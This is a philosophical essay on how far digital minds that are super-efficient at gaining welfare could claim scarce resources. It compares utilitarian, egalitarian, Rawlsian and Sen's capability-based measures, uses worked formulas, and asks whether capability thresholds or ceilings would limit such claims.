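# Capability Ceilings and the Claims of Digital Super-Beneficiaries

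## Super-beneficiaries and three ways of measuring what is owed

A digital mind is a computer system with mental states that matter morally, such as conscious experience. If such minds come to exist, they will use some of the same resources as people, such as energy and money, and may benefit far more from each unit. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider what would follow if the energy that sustains one human life for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, a total of 120 months of digital life. If there is not enough energy for both, the case for supporting the digital minds looks strong, but a society that always reasoned this way might leave humans with very little.

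Philosophers of distributive justice disagree about who should get a scarce resource, partly because they measure benefit differently. Shulman and Bostrom measure it as welfare. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen proposed looking instead at what each person is able to do and be, which is called the capability approach. Some of its defenders hold that a person's claims end once they are able to do enough. Nobody seems to have fully worked out yet what that view would imply for digital minds.

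The philosopher Robert Nozick described the basic difficulty in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), as an objection to utilitarianism, the view that one ought to maximize total utility, or welfare. He imagined "utility monsters" who gain far more from every sacrifice than the people making it lose. Utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone to them, which Nozick thought plainly unacceptable. Ten years later, Derek Parfit granted that it is hard to imagine a life millions of times as much worth living as the best human life, but observed that a large enough population leads to a similar result even if nobody in it is extraordinary.

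Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could make this thought experiment a practical matter. They find the word "monster" pejorative, so they use *super-beneficiary* for "a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources". Efficiency here means well-being per unit of resources, so a super-beneficiary need not have an unusually good life. A mind that lives about as well as a human on a hundredth of the resources would qualify, but one that is a thousand times as happy and needs a thousand times the resources would not.

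A being might also have a stronger claim to resources because it matters more, regardless of how much it benefits from them. Shulman and Bostrom call a being with superhuman moral status a *super-patient*. They take the clearest version of the idea from the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who argues that one should weight an interest by the moral status of whoever has it, and that status depends on psychological capacities which come in degrees. On that view, if a human has a status of 1, a benefit of 1,000 units to a super-beneficiary with human status counts as much as a benefit of 1 unit to a super-patient with a status of 1,000. Other philosophers deny that anything can rank above the "full moral status" of a human being, and some think that higher status would create separate duties instead of giving a being's interests more weight. Super-beneficiaries raise a problem even without superhuman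 status, as long as a digital mind could matter as much as a person does.

### Nine routes to superhuman welfare

Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways in which digital minds might get more welfare from a given resource. Some would make a single mind more efficient, while others would let the same resources support many more minds. The last column of the table, added here, classifies each way on this basis.

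| Route | How it would raise welfare per unit of resource | Where the gain falls |
|---|---|---|
| Reproductive capacity | Software copies quickly and exactly, given hardware to run it | More minds |
| Cost of living | Computing and virtual goods may cost much less than food, housing and transport | Mostly more minds |
| Subjective speed | Faster hardware fits more experienced time into a calendar year | One mind |
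| Hedonic skew | A mind could spend nearly all its time in pleasant states | One mind |
| Hedonic range | A mind could feel pleasures beyond anything a human brain can produce | One mind |
| Inexpensive preferences | A mind could have desires that cost almost nothing to satisfy | One mind |
| Preference strength | A mind could have desires stronger than any human's | One mind |
| Objective list goods and flourishing | A mind could have more knowledge, deeper friendships or greater achievements | One mind |
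| Mind scale | Minds much smaller or larger than a human's might yield more welfare for their cost | Either |

Both hedonic routes start from the fact that evolution did not shape human feelings to make people happy. Hunger regulates the pleasure of eating, and boredom and tolerance wear down most other pleasures. A designer could leave those mechanisms out. The argument about hedonic range adds that evolution had more reason to produce extreme pains than extreme pleasures. An animal that stays in a fire for a few moments can lose all its remaining chances to reproduce, but no single meal or mating gains it anything comparable as quickly. Shulman and Bostrom infer that an engineered mind might have pleasures as good as the worst torments are bad. They call this the more speculative of the two ideas, and it assumes that the intensity of a feeling tracks how strongly it moves an animal to act.

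Preferences are easier to engineer, since one can ascribe them to a system without settling whether it is conscious. A digital mind could want there to be at least fourteen stars, and that desire would be satisfied without taking anything from anyone. Many philosophers would reply that satisfying such a desire does nobody any good, and some exclude "unreasonable" desires from well-being for this reason. Even if such desires don't count, a digital mind could still be a super-beneficiary if it had ordinary desires, such as for friendship or achievement, that virtual reality could satisfy with few resources.

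Superhumanly strong preferences face a technical obstacle. In John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's standard theory, a utility function u represents an agent's choices among gambles. Multiplying u by a positive number or adding a constant changes none of those choices, so 1,000u + 5 represents them equally well. Choices therefore cannot show that one mind wants something a thousand times as much as another does. Comparing the two requires a further rule that puts them on a common scale. Rules that give every agent an equal say mostly prevent anyone from being a super-beneficiary by having stronger preferences. Shulman and Bostrom object that such rules might give a thermostat the same weight as a complex mind.

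The size of mind that yields the most total welfare from a fixed budget depends on how fast welfare grows with the resources a mind uses. To illustrate Shulman and Bostrom's point with a formula, suppose a mind that uses k units of resources has a welfare of k^a. A budget of B units then supports B/k such minds, and their total welfare is B × k^(a−1). With a budget of 100 and a = 0.5, one mind using all 100 units has a welfare of 10, while a hundred minds using 1 unit each have a total of 100. With a = 2, the single large mind has a welfare of 10,000 and the hundred small ones still have 100. So the best policy is to create either many tiny minds or a few giant ones, unless the curve happens to bend near human size. Shulman and Bostrom find such a coincidence a little suspicious, though they allow that it would be less surprising if the concept of well-being is itself anchored in human experience.

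No single theory of well-being supports all nine routes. Hedonists, who identify well-being with pleasure, don't count preference strength, and desire theorists, who care only about satisfied desires, can ignore hedonic range. A low cost of living helps on almost any theory. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, because there are so many routes, at least one will very probably work once technology is mature. This is a reasonable argument that super-beneficiaries are possible, but it doesn't make them easy to identify. As *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) points out, future digital minds might have strong desires and few or no conscious experiences. A desire theorist could consider such a mind a super-beneficiary, while a hedonist would think it had almost no welfare.

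### What experts expect

In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people on this question in February and March 2025, including 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. They defined a digital mind more narrowly than above, as any computer system with a capacity for subjective experience, and told respondents to consider only systems whose capacity for welfare is at least roughly that of a typical human. For the question about super-beneficiaries, they also told respondents to assume that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040.

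Respondents estimated what share of all digital-mind welfare, ten years after that first mind, would come from minds with more than 1,000 times the welfare capacity of a typical human. The median answer was 7.5%, the mean was 23.1%, and the most common answer was 0%. The mean is about three times the median, which suggests that a minority gave very high figures.

Sceptical respondents doubted that anyone could build such minds within ten years, and saw little commercial reason to try because many smaller systems would be cheaper and easier to manage. Some thought that welfare grows more slowly than computing power, so a much larger mind might make finer distinctions between feelings without feeling much more. Others questioned whether "1,000 times a human's welfare" means anything when the minds being compared are so different.

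Respondents on the other side saw no reason for welfare to level off near the human maximum once biology no longer limits it. Faster hardware could raise the total even if each moment felt no better than a human one. Some suggested that humans may already be super-beneficiaries relative to insects, and some thought that utilitarians might build such minds on purpose. A few very large minds could also hold nearly all welfare, in which case the true share is likely close to either zero or 100%. If so, one should probably read a middling answer as a rough probability that super-beneficiaries will dominate, since hardly anyone who accepts the argument would expect the share itself to be 7.5%.

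These figures are of little use for judging super-beneficiaries in Shulman and Bostrom's sense, because they concern the capacity of individual minds. A billion digital minds that were cheap to run and had human-sized welfare would not have counted. The same respondents were much less sceptical about large numbers of minds. Their median estimates suggested that digital minds together could match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first one. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who already took digital minds seriously, which is a reason to discount both results. This bias less easily explains the difference between the two results, which suggests that the problem may arise from many digital minds well before it arises from any one extraordinary mind.

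### Resources, welfare and capability

What someone is owed depends partly on how one measures *advantage*, the term philosophers use for how well off someone is for the purposes of justice. One can measure a person's resources, such as income or computer time; their welfare, in the sense of pleasure or satisfied desire; or, as Sen does, what they are able to do and be.

*Poor, Relatively Speaking* (Sen 1983) uses a bicycle to distinguish a commodity from the ability and the pleasure it may bring. A bicycle has the characteristic of providing transport, which gives someone who can ride the ability to move about, and moving about may bring pleasure. *Sen's Capability Approach*, an article in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds the case of a person without legs who happens to find the bicycle delightful. If we count resources, this person is level with any other owner of a bicycle,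 and if we count pleasure, he or she may be ahead. Only a measure of ability shows that the person still has no transport.

Sen had used a similar case four years earlier to argue that the other measures miss something even when combined. *Equality of What?* (Sen 1979), a lecture at Stanford University, describes a cheerful disabled man who would be expensive to help. A utilitarian would spend the money where it produced more utility, perhaps on someone Sen calls a "pleasure-wizard". Someone who wanted to equalise welfare would see no problem, because the man is as happy as anyone else. A follower of John Rawls, who measured advantage by "primary goods" such as rights, opportunities and income, would find that the man has the same goods as others. If we still think he has a claim to help, Sen argued, the reason must be that he cannot move about. Sen called the ability to do such things a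 basic capability. His other examples were the ability to be nourished, clothed and sheltered and the ability to take part in the life of the community.

A super-beneficiary is in some ways the reverse of Sen's cheerful man, who lacks an important ability but does not count as deprived on a measure of welfare. A digital mind might lack nothing important and still gain an enormous amount of welfare from one more unit of resources. A measure of capability supports the man's claim but might not support the digital mind's, although Sen was not writing about machines.

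Robeyns (2017), in *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice*, uses the standard definitions. *Functionings* are what a person does or is, such as travelling, being well nourished or being part of a supportive social network. A *capability* is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning. Someone who stays at home has the capability to travel if they could travel if they wanted to. Functionings need not be valuable, so being ill and killing animals also count. The combinations of functionings open to a person usually matter most. Robeyns describes a poor single parent who could either take a job and feed the family or stay at home and look after the children properly, but could not do both. Each opportunity is real on its own, but a list of separate opportunities would not show that the parent has to choose between them.

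How much functioning a person gets out of a resource depends on *conversion factors*, which Robeyns divides into personal, social and environmental. Whether a bicycle makes someone mobile depends on their physical condition, whether local custom lets women ride, and the state of the roads. Public policy can change many of these factors. Wheelchairs and accessible buses, for example, make it much easier for a person who cannot walk to get around. For a digital mind, the corresponding factors might include the efficiency of its code, the law on what it may own, and the speed of its network connection.

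Sen put these ideas into symbols in 1985, and Schokkaert, in *The capabilities approach*, explains the notation. Leaving out the subscripts that mark each person, the functionings someone achieves are

b = f(c(x))

Here x is the bundle of goods the person has. The function c turns those goods into a list of their characteristics, and it is the same for everybody, since a bicycle offers transport no matter who owns it. The function f is one way this person could use those characteristics. Conversion factors affect f, so the same goods can lead to different lives. The result, b, is the list of functionings the person achieves.

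Most people can use their goods in more than one way, and can choose among several bundles of goods. Let F contain every way of using goods that the person can actually manage, and let X contain every bundle within the person's means. The *capability set* is then

Q(X) = { b : b = f(c(x)) for some f in F and some x in X }

The capability set contains every combination of functionings that the person could reach by choosing an available bundle and using it in a feasible way. Saith (2001), in *Capabilities*, gives the example of a person with a sack of rice and a bicycle, whose characteristics are nutrition and transport. Riding the bicycle uses energy, so the person can either be moderately nourished and transported, or be well nourished and stay put. Those two combinations make up the whole capability set. Being both well nourished and transported would take more rice or a less tiring way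 to travel. Someone with a parasitic infection would be poorly nourished on the same rice.

A person's capability set contains information that the life they end up leading does not. A rich man who fasts for religious reasons and a poor man who starves may be equally undernourished, but the rich man could have eaten. Sen therefore measures advantage by the capability set, and not just by the life a person leads.

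If one capability set contains everything in another and more besides, it offers at least as much freedom. When neither contains the other, one way to compare them is to count their options. Schokkaert reports a 1990 theorem by Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu, who showed that this method follows from three conditions that seem harmless: all sets with a single option offer equal freedom, having two options is better than having only one of them, and adding the same new option to two sets never changes which ranks higher. Sen objected that counting ignores how good the options are. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article gives the example of a tenth brand of washing powder, which adds an option but matters much less than a vote. The objection is important for digital minds because software could easily have an astronomical number of trivially different things to do. If counting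 were the right method, such a mind would be better off than any human simply because it had more options.

A hypothetical case shows what would change if we measured capability instead of welfare. Suppose two digital minds run on identical hardware, read the same books and finish the same projects, but the designers of one made all its pleasures a thousand times as intense. The two have equal resources. On a hedonistic measure of welfare, one is vastly better off. But their capability sets are almost the same, because the extra pleasure comes at the end of Sen's sequence, as a reaction to what the mind does.

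They are only almost the same because Sen does not exclude happiness. Schokkaert explains that Sen thinks happiness is best included as one of the functionings in b, alongside being nourished or being able to move about. The thousandfold difference therefore becomes a difference in one entry on the list, and its importance depends on the weight given to that entry, which the capability approach itself does not fix.

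Other routes to superhuman welfare carry over more directly to capabilities. A mind that needs little energy to stay alive has a favourable conversion factor, so the same resources give it a larger capability set. Greater knowledge and deeper friendships are themselves functionings. A digital mind could therefore produce capability, as well as welfare, with superhuman efficiency. Sen noted at the end of his 1979 lecture that one could use an index of capabilities much as utilitarians use utility, judging the strength of each claim by how much it would add to the index. Under such a rule, the most efficient digital mind would again have the strongest claim.

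## How efficiency becomes a claim on resources

Sen begins his 1979 lecture with a group of people sharing a uniform cake of fixed size. Each person gets utility only from their own slice, and each mouthful adds less than the one before. A utilitarian wants the largest possible total utility, regardless of who enjoys it. Moving a crumb raises the total if it would add more utility on another plate, so the utilitarian keeps moving crumbs until everyone has the same *marginal utility*, the utility that one more unit would add.

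Equal marginal utility is a kind of equality, and some utilitarians have thought it the right kind. Richard Hare held that giving equal weight to everyone's equal interests leads to utilitarianism. John Harsanyi claimed that only utilitarianism avoids discriminating unfairly between equally urgent needs. Sen replies that equal marginal utility does not guarantee that people are equally well off overall. If everyone has the same utility function, equalizing marginal utility gives them equal shares and therefore equal total utility. Sen calls this "egalitarianism by serendipity", because utilitarians don't aim for equal totals and get them only when people are alike.

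Because people differ, Sen changes the example. Person A is disabled and gets half the utility that person B, a "pleasure-wizard", gets from any given income. B gains more from each extra unit of income, so a utilitarian gives B the larger income. A is then worse off both because A gets less utility from the same income and because A receives less income.

Sen limits his objection to people who have less utility in total and also gain less from the next unit of income. Someone who gets less utility at every level of income may still gain more from the next unit, and then a utilitarian would help him. Suppose a man has to spend 20 units on a wheelchair before money does him any good, and after that benefits from it as much as anyone. His utility from x units is √(x − 20), while his neighbour's is √x. Out of 100 units, a utilitarian would give him 60 and the neighbour 40, which leaves them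 equally well off.

The example also treats utility as a fact about people, such as how much pleasure they feel. We could instead define equal marginal utilities as equal moral importance. Anyone who thinks that A should have the money would then assign A the higher marginal utility, and utilitarianism could never give a wrong answer. Sen thinks few people resist this version because it has so little content. There would also be no super-beneficiaries, by definition, even though what each mind feels and wants would stay the same.

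The objection requires only that A's disadvantage count for something, since a utilitarian considers just the size of the gain. In 1973 Sen had defended a principle close to the claim that disadvantage always outweighs efficiency, but he concedes in the lecture that this principle demands more than the argument needs.

### Why the advantage is squared

Suppose a human gets a utility of √x from x units of some resource, and a digital mind gets k√y from y units, where k measures how much more efficient the digital mind is. The square root is only an illustration of diminishing returns. It means the human needs four times as many units to be twice as well off.

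The next unit adds about 1/(2√x) to the human's utility and k/(2√y) to the mind's. The total is greatest when these are equal:

1/(2√x) = k/(2√y), so √y = k√x, and y = k²x

With equal shares, the mind would gain k times as much as the human from one more unit. A utilitarian therefore has to keep adding to the mind's share until one more unit would benefit both equally. On a square-root utility curve, marginal utility falls by a factor of k when the share grows by a factor of k², so the mind gets k² times the human's share.

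When k = 2, as it is for the pleasure-wizard, 100 units are split 80 to 20. When k = 1,000, the ratio is a million to one, and the human gets about 0.0001 units.

The gap in welfare widens too. With 50 units each, B would be twice as well off as A, but after the utilitarian division B is four times as well off. A's utility falls from 7.1 to 4.5 and B's rises from 14.1 to 17.9, raising the total by about 5%. Sen complains that utilitarians would accept even the most blatant inequality for the smallest gain in the total, and here the gain is fairly small.

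Digital minds can also reduce the human's share through their number rather than their efficiency. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, raises the objection that Shulman and Bostrom conflate one mind outweighing a human with many minds doing so. The formula separates the two cases. Each of n digital minds gets k² times the human's share, so together they get nk² times as much. If there are a thousand minds, each only as efficient as a human, the human still gets an equal share, one part in 1,001. It would take a million such minds to draw as many resources as a single mind with k = 1,000.

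### A Victorian version of the argument

The economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth had reached the same conclusion a century before Sen's lecture, in *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879). He assumed that pleasure grows more slowly as its means increase, and asked how to divide those means for the greatest happiness. He said that one person has a greater capacity for happiness than another if the first gets more pleasure from the same means and also more from the same increase in means. This definition covers both disadvantages in Sen's example.

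Edgeworth's method distributes resources in small increments. Everyone starts with just enough to bring them to the zero point of happiness. The first increment goes to someone with the highest capacity for pleasure, and the next to someone else with the same capacity, since the first person would now gain less. Once another increment would do more good for people with the next-highest capacity, they start receiving increments too. The result is that "the more capable of pleasure shall have more means".

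If society did not guarantee the minimum, the less capable might fall below it. Edgeworth thought they would not fall far, because no amount of refined pleasure could make up for severe physical privation, and in a famine even people with unequal capacities should get nearly equal shares. The square-root formula leaves this out because it gives a person with nothing zero utility instead of the negative utility of agony. If we counted the agony, a utilitarian would have a much stronger reason to meet the human's basic needs first. But that reason might still be too weak if the digital mind's pleasures were as intense as Shulman and Bostrom imagine.

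Baccini (2025), in *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism*, traces the idea to a book that Edgeworth published in 1877. There the pleasure of a sentient being is

k(f(y) − f(β))

where y is the amount of stimulus it receives, β is the least stimulus that gives it any pleasure, f is a curve with diminishing returns, and k is its capacity for pleasure. The formula k√y is the special case in which f is a square root and β is zero. Edgeworth found that an equal division of material means was best only among beings at the same level of evolution. He also noticed that cheapness matters. A hundred philosophers would be happier than a hundred capuchin monkeys, but the food that keeps the monkeys happy might not feed twenty philosophers.

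Edgeworth had no good evidence about anyone's k. He thought a famous gorilla, Mr. Pongo, should count for less than a human, and he ranked human races, sexes and classes in a similar way. He granted that nobody could measure capacity precisely, but thought people could already judge it roughly. Baccini argues that the hierarchy was part of the theory from the start and made existing privileges look scientific. This doesn't refute the formula, which only describes what follows if beings differ in k, but it is a good reason to be suspicious when people claim to know the values, including for digital minds.

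Later economists often used diminishing returns to argue for more equality. Pigou, in *The Economics of Welfare*, held that moving income from a rich person to a poor one "of similar temperament" must raise total satisfaction, because it satisfies more intense wants. He conceded that this would be seriously doubtful if the rich were inherently able to get more satisfaction from the same income. But he thought such differences among people come largely from habit and upbringing, and would fade once the poor had been better off for long enough. This reply does not work if a digital mind's efficiency comes from its design or its cheap hardware, because giving humans more money would not close the gap.

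### How much protection diminishing returns give

The square-root curve already has diminishing returns, and the human still ends up with almost nothing when k = 1,000. So we need to know how quickly the returns diminish, and for whom, not just that welfare may grow more slowly than computing power, as some of Caviola and Saad's respondents pointed out.

If returns do not diminish, so that the human's utility is x and the mind's is ky, each unit of resources does more good when it goes to the mind, so the mind gets everything even if k is only 1.01.

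If only the human has diminishing returns, the human gets a fixed amount. Suppose the human's utility is √x and the mind's is 0.1 × y. The human's marginal utility falls to 0.1 at 25 units, and every further unit should go to the mind. The human therefore gets 25 units whether the total is 100 or a million. This case is plausible. Shulman and Bostrom expect the gains from running a mind faster to be close to linear at low speeds, where doubling the speed takes about twice as much hardware, and to diminish only near the limits of the technology. Boredom and tolerance also contribute to diminishing returns in humans, and a designer could weaken both in a digital mind.

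The human gets a larger share when returns diminish faster for both sides. With logarithmic curves, ln x and k ln y, the mind gets k times the human's share instead of k². That still leaves the human with only 0.1 units out of 100 when k = 1,000. The human does much better if both curves level off towards a maximum. Suppose the human's utility is 1 − e^(−x) and the mind's is 1,000 × (1 − e^(−y)). The mind should then get ln 1,000, or about 6.9, more units than the human, unless there are fewer than 6.9 units in total, in which case the human gets nothing. Out of 100 units, the human gets 46.5 and the mind 53.5.

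*A Bestiary of Utility Monsters* (Barta, 2021) classifies utility monsters by the shape of their utility curves and compares each with ordinary people whose marginal utility falls until they have had enough.

| Barta's name | The monster's curve | What a utilitarian leaves for others |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | Rises at a constant rate, always faster than anyone else's | Nothing |
| Sub-optimal | Rises at a constant but lower rate | A fixed amount, less than they could benefit from |
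| Para-optimal | Rises towards a limit | Nearly as much as they could benefit from, if supplies are large |
| Optimal | Rises to a peak at a finite amount | All they could benefit from, if supplies are sufficient |
| Supra-optimal | Rises faster and faster | By Barta's account, all they could benefit from, with the rest going to the monster |

The last row holds only if someone hands out resources one unit at a time. Sen warns in a footnote that increasing marginal utility causes deeper difficulties for the rule of equal margins. For example, suppose the human's utility is √x, the mind's is y²/100, and there are 100 units to divide. The mind's first unit adds only 0.01, while even the human's hundredth adds about 0.05. Giving each unit to whoever gains the most from it would therefore send all 100 to the human, for a total utility of 10. Giving all 100 to the mind would produce a total of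 100, so a utilitarian who looks ahead would give the mind almost everything from the beginning.

Barta thinks we can rule out most of the troubling types, because nobody can consume infinite resources and a finite mind cannot have infinite utility. But he grants that a being could still want every resource that exists. The calculations above require only a curve that keeps rising over the amounts actually available, not an infinite quantity of anything.

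A tiny share of a large total can still be a large amount. On the square-root curves with k = 100, the human gets about 0.01% of the total. Shulman and Bostrom consider a compromise with that division, and suggest that ordinary humans might find it at least 90% as desirable as having everything, given the astronomical wealth that digital minds could create. This works only if the amount the human gets grows with the total. It does on the square-root curves, but when the mind's returns are linear, the human gets only a fixed amount.

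### Equal welfare and equal goods

Equalising total utility instead of marginal utility would avoid the utilitarian result. With the same square-root curves, this requires √x = k√y, so x = k²y. The shares are reversed, with the disabled person now getting 80 units and the pleasure-wizard 20. If a human and a digital mind with k = 1,000 share 100 units, the human gets almost all of them. The table gives rounded figures for that case under three rules.

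| Rule | Human's units | Mind's units | Human's utility | Mind's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the sum | 0.0001 | 99.9999 | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| Equalise total utility | 99.9999 | 0.0001 | 10 | 10 |
| Equalise resources | 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 7,071 |

Equalising total utility is not obviously unjust to the mind, since it is as well off as the human with a millionth of the resources. But their combined utility falls from about 10,000 to 20. Moving one unit of resources from the human to the mind would lower the human's utility by about 0.05 and raise the mind's by about 990.

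Sen makes a general version of this complaint against *leximin*, the rule that improves the position of the worst-off first, then of the next worst-off, and so on. Leximin ranks a society with utilities of 3 and 2 above one with 4 and 1, one with 10 and 1, or even one with a million and 1. Neither the size of the better-off person's loss nor the number of better-off people who lose affects the ranking.

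Sen reports a theorem that if a rule always favours the worse-off person when only two people's interests are at stake, it must also favour that person against any number of better-off people. The theorem applies to rules that can rank any possible distribution of utilities and that compare two distributions using only the utilities in them. Such a rule therefore can't be softened by giving a worse-off person priority over one better-off person but not over many. A different kind of rule, which gives extra weight to gains for the worse-off but not absolute priority, would avoid the problem.

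Leximin also rewards people for being hard to please. Sen imagines someone who needs champagne and caviar to reach the utility that others get from a sandwich and beer, and who would therefore be entitled to more income. Digital minds could make this worse, because someone could build a mind that needed enormous resources to be even slightly content.

Rawls avoids both problems by comparing people's primary goods instead of their utility. Once everyone has equal basic liberties, inequalities in the other goods are acceptable only if they benefit the worst-off. Rawls holds people responsible for their own ends, so neither an expensive taste nor a talent for pleasure gives anyone a claim to more income. In the simple case of 100 units, the human and the digital mind would get 50 each, whatever the value of k.

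Under Rawls's theory, a disability gives nobody a claim to extra income either. Rawls defended setting such cases aside on the grounds that they can distract our moral perception by making us think of people distant from us whose fate arouses pity and anxiety. Sen replies that hard cases exist, and that leaving them out for fear of making a mistake may guarantee the opposite mistake. The problem also extends well beyond disability, because needs vary with health, climate, working conditions and body size. Sen accuses Rawls of a kind of "fetishism", by which he means treating goods as advantages in themselves rather than considering what they do for people.

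Differences in need would be far larger between humans and digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a government that pays everyone an equal basic income. If digital minds multiplied quickly and qualified for it, the payment would have to fall below what a human needs to survive, though a digital mind could still live on it. If the government instead allocated money by how much each payment achieved, it would fund a year of life for a digital mind before a day of life for a human. Equal payments would stop one very efficient mind from taking a human's share, but they would not protect humans from a very large number of minds that each need little to live on.

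### The contented man

Each of the three rules captures something, but Sen used the case of the cheerful disabled man to argue that even a combination of them would leave something out.

For example, suppose the man and his neighbours all have the same income and a utility of 10. A device that would let him move about costs 20 units and would raise his utility by 1, while the same money would raise a pleasure-wizard's by 5. A utilitarian would give the money to the wizard. Neither of the other two rules provides a reason to buy the device, so a weighted average of all three would not either.

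Sen's alternative, *basic capability equality*, requires society to equalise abilities such as moving about. The man's cheerfulness doesn't affect whether he has these abilities. Under this rule, a digital mind would have a claim to more energy if it lacked an ability that others had, but not merely because the energy would please it.

Sen rejects *welfarism*, the view that the goodness of a situation depends only on how much utility people have in it. One can reject welfarism and still give pleasure some weight, or give some pleasures less weight than others. Sen admits that basic capability equality needs an index to combine different abilities, and that the weights will depend on a society's culture. He offers basic capability equality as a partial guide to the part of morality that concerns equality, and says that his criticisms of the other views stand even if people reject it.

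### Adding up capabilities

Basic capability equality departs from utilitarianism by measuring capability instead of utility and by equalising instead of summing. The first change does not require the second, since a society could also apply leximin to an index of capabilities or, as Sen remarked, sum it as utilitarians sum utility.

Suppose a disabled man gets √x units of mobility from an income of x, while a neighbour who can walk gets 2√y from an income of y. These are the same curves as in the pleasure-wizard example, but they now measure mobility. If we divide 100 units of income to maximise total mobility, the man gets 20 and the neighbour 80, which gives them 4.5 and 17.9 units of mobility. As before, the person who gets less from each unit of income also receives less income. If we equalise mobility instead, the man gets 80 units of income and the neighbour 20. The man benefits because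 we equalise mobility, and measuring capability is not enough on its own.

Adding up also favours digital minds that are efficient at producing abilities rather than pleasure. Suppose the index counts knowledge, and a digital mind can learn a thousand times as much as a human from the same energy, with the same square-root curves as before. If we add up the index, the mind gets a million times the human's share, as it did when we added up utility.

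The digital mind has a claim to more energy as long as that energy would let it do something more that counts, and its claim is usually stronger than the human's. To end its claims, someone would have to decide how much knowledge or mobility is enough, and Sen's lecture does not set a level for either.

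## What brings a capability claim to an end

A being's claims on resources end only if people settle which capabilities count, how much of each is enough, and whether gains beyond that level still give others a reason to provide more. A level is a *capability ceiling* if gains beyond it give others no reason to provide more. A being that has reached the ceiling in every capability that counts is *saturated*. A ceiling limits only what others owe a being, so a saturated digital mind could still buy more energy or accept it as a gift.

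Schramme's (2015) comment on Sridhar Venkatapuram's capability theory of health, *The metric and the threshold problem for theories of health justice*, separates the first two matters. The metric problem is to decide which parts of life are important enough to concern justice, and the threshold problem is to decide how much we owe each other in those parts. Solving both leaves the third matter open. A country with a minimum wage has chosen a threshold, but that doesn't imply that pay above the minimum is unimportant.

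### What happens when one part is missing

Suppose first that every functioning has a threshold, and nobody has claims above it, but there is no list of the functionings that count. Software might be capable of an enormous number of functionings, many of them trivial. If it takes one unit of energy to bring a functioning up to its threshold, a human with ten functionings can claim ten units, and a digital mind with a million can claim a million. Each claim ends at its threshold, but the digital mind has so many claims that the ceiling doesn't protect anyone else's share of resources.

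A short list of capabilities does not help limit claims if its entries are too broad. Venkatapuram combines all the capabilities that the philosopher Martha Nussbaum considers central into a single "meta-capability" to be healthy. Schramme objects that if one capability covers everything that is good for people, its value seems limitless, and we can no longer ask how important it is compared with anything else.

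Health also shows what happens without a threshold. Doctors usually understand health as the absence of disease, so anyone without a disease is healthy. The World Health Organization defines it as "complete physical, mental and social well-being", and public health researchers treat it as a matter of degree. On those views more health is always better, and Schramme points out that the idea itself includes no stopping point. Venkatapuram names a level, one "commensurate with equal human dignity in the modern world", but leaves each society to work out what that means. Schramme doubts that this sets any real limit.

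Schramme argues that the highest possible level of a capability would be in everybody's interest, including that of people who choose not to use it, only if capabilities cost nothing to provide. He suggests starting instead with severe diseases to learn what people need. He argues that a debilitating disease is bad for us, but lacking the highest possible level of a capability is not.

Finally, suppose a list has thresholds, but gains above them still count. A human and a digital mind share 100 units of energy, and each needs 10 to reach every threshold. Once both have 10, society divides the rest to maximise total utility on the same square-root curves as before, with the mind a thousand times as efficient. The human gets 10 units and the mind gets 90. If they share a million units instead, the human still gets 10. The thresholds guarantee the human far more than the 0.0001 units it would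 get from a utilitarian dividing 100, but they don't bring the mind's claims to an end.

### Nussbaum's list and Sen's refusal

Nussbaum has proposed ten capabilities that she considers central to human life in every culture:

- life
- bodily health
- bodily integrity
- senses, imagination and thought
- emotions
- practical reason
- affiliation with others
- relations with other species
- play
- control over one's political and material environment

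Nussbaum derives her list of capabilities from the idea of human dignity. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she wants national constitutions to guarantee each capability to everyone up to a threshold. She thinks a person below the threshold cannot live in a truly human way. Eating just enough to survive, for example, would not meet it. This standard is awkward to apply to a computer program.

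Nussbaum also denies that the central capabilities can be measured on a single scale. Better health does not make up for losing the vote. Schramme thinks this makes it difficult to compare people's overall advantage, since it is hard to say whether someone without access to books is worse off than someone with no control over their environment. Thresholds partly avoid the difficulty, because we can tell that both people have too little of something without ranking their losses. If capabilities have no common scale, nobody can add them into a total for an efficient digital mind to maximise.

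Sen refuses to draw up a permanent list of capabilities. He argues that anyone who insists on a list "fixed forever" denies that a society's understanding can progress and leaves too little to public debate. He wants the people concerned to decide which functionings matter, through public reasoning and democratic procedures. Axelsen and Nielsen add in *Capabilitarian Sufficiency* that Sen sees having a say in what goes on the list as itself a freedom people ought to have. Sen does think people can easily agree on some basic capabilities.

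Nussbaum is willing to revise her list too, so her disagreement with Sen is largely about who has the authority to write it. A ceiling would be less secure if public discussion determined the list, because a society could then reopen the claims of a saturated being by adding a capability. Digital minds that took part might propose abilities that no human has and of which they themselves had far too little. Sen's approach doesn't require anyone to accept such proposals, but it doesn't rule them out in advance.

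Other writers look for a middle way. Ingrid Robeyns proposes criteria for drawing up a separate list for each use of the approach, and Sabina Alkire thinks people must select capabilities again for each purpose and place. Axelsen and Nielsen sort capabilities into three categories: those that meet physical needs, such as nourishment; those that people need to form and pursue their own aims, such as critical thinking; and those that people need to live as members of a community, such as political freedom. They use categories partly to avoid the complaint that any particular list arbitrarily leaves out valuable capabilities. But categories don't limit the number of capabilities, so that limit depends on their further requirement that only capabilities of central importance count as matters of justice.

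### Pleasure as an entry on the list

Even a short list of sensible entries can readmit claims based on superhuman pleasure if it includes happiness, which Sen counts among the functionings, and happiness has no upper limit. Nussbaum's list has the same weakness, because her entry on senses, imagination and thought includes being able to have pleasurable experiences.

One might hope to solve this by giving happiness a small weight. A range of weights is sometimes enough to settle a question. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates how Sen would deal with disagreement about weights, using four people who think literacy should have ½, ⅓, ¼ or ⅕ of the weight of health. All four prefer one unit of literacy and two of health to two of literacy and one of health.

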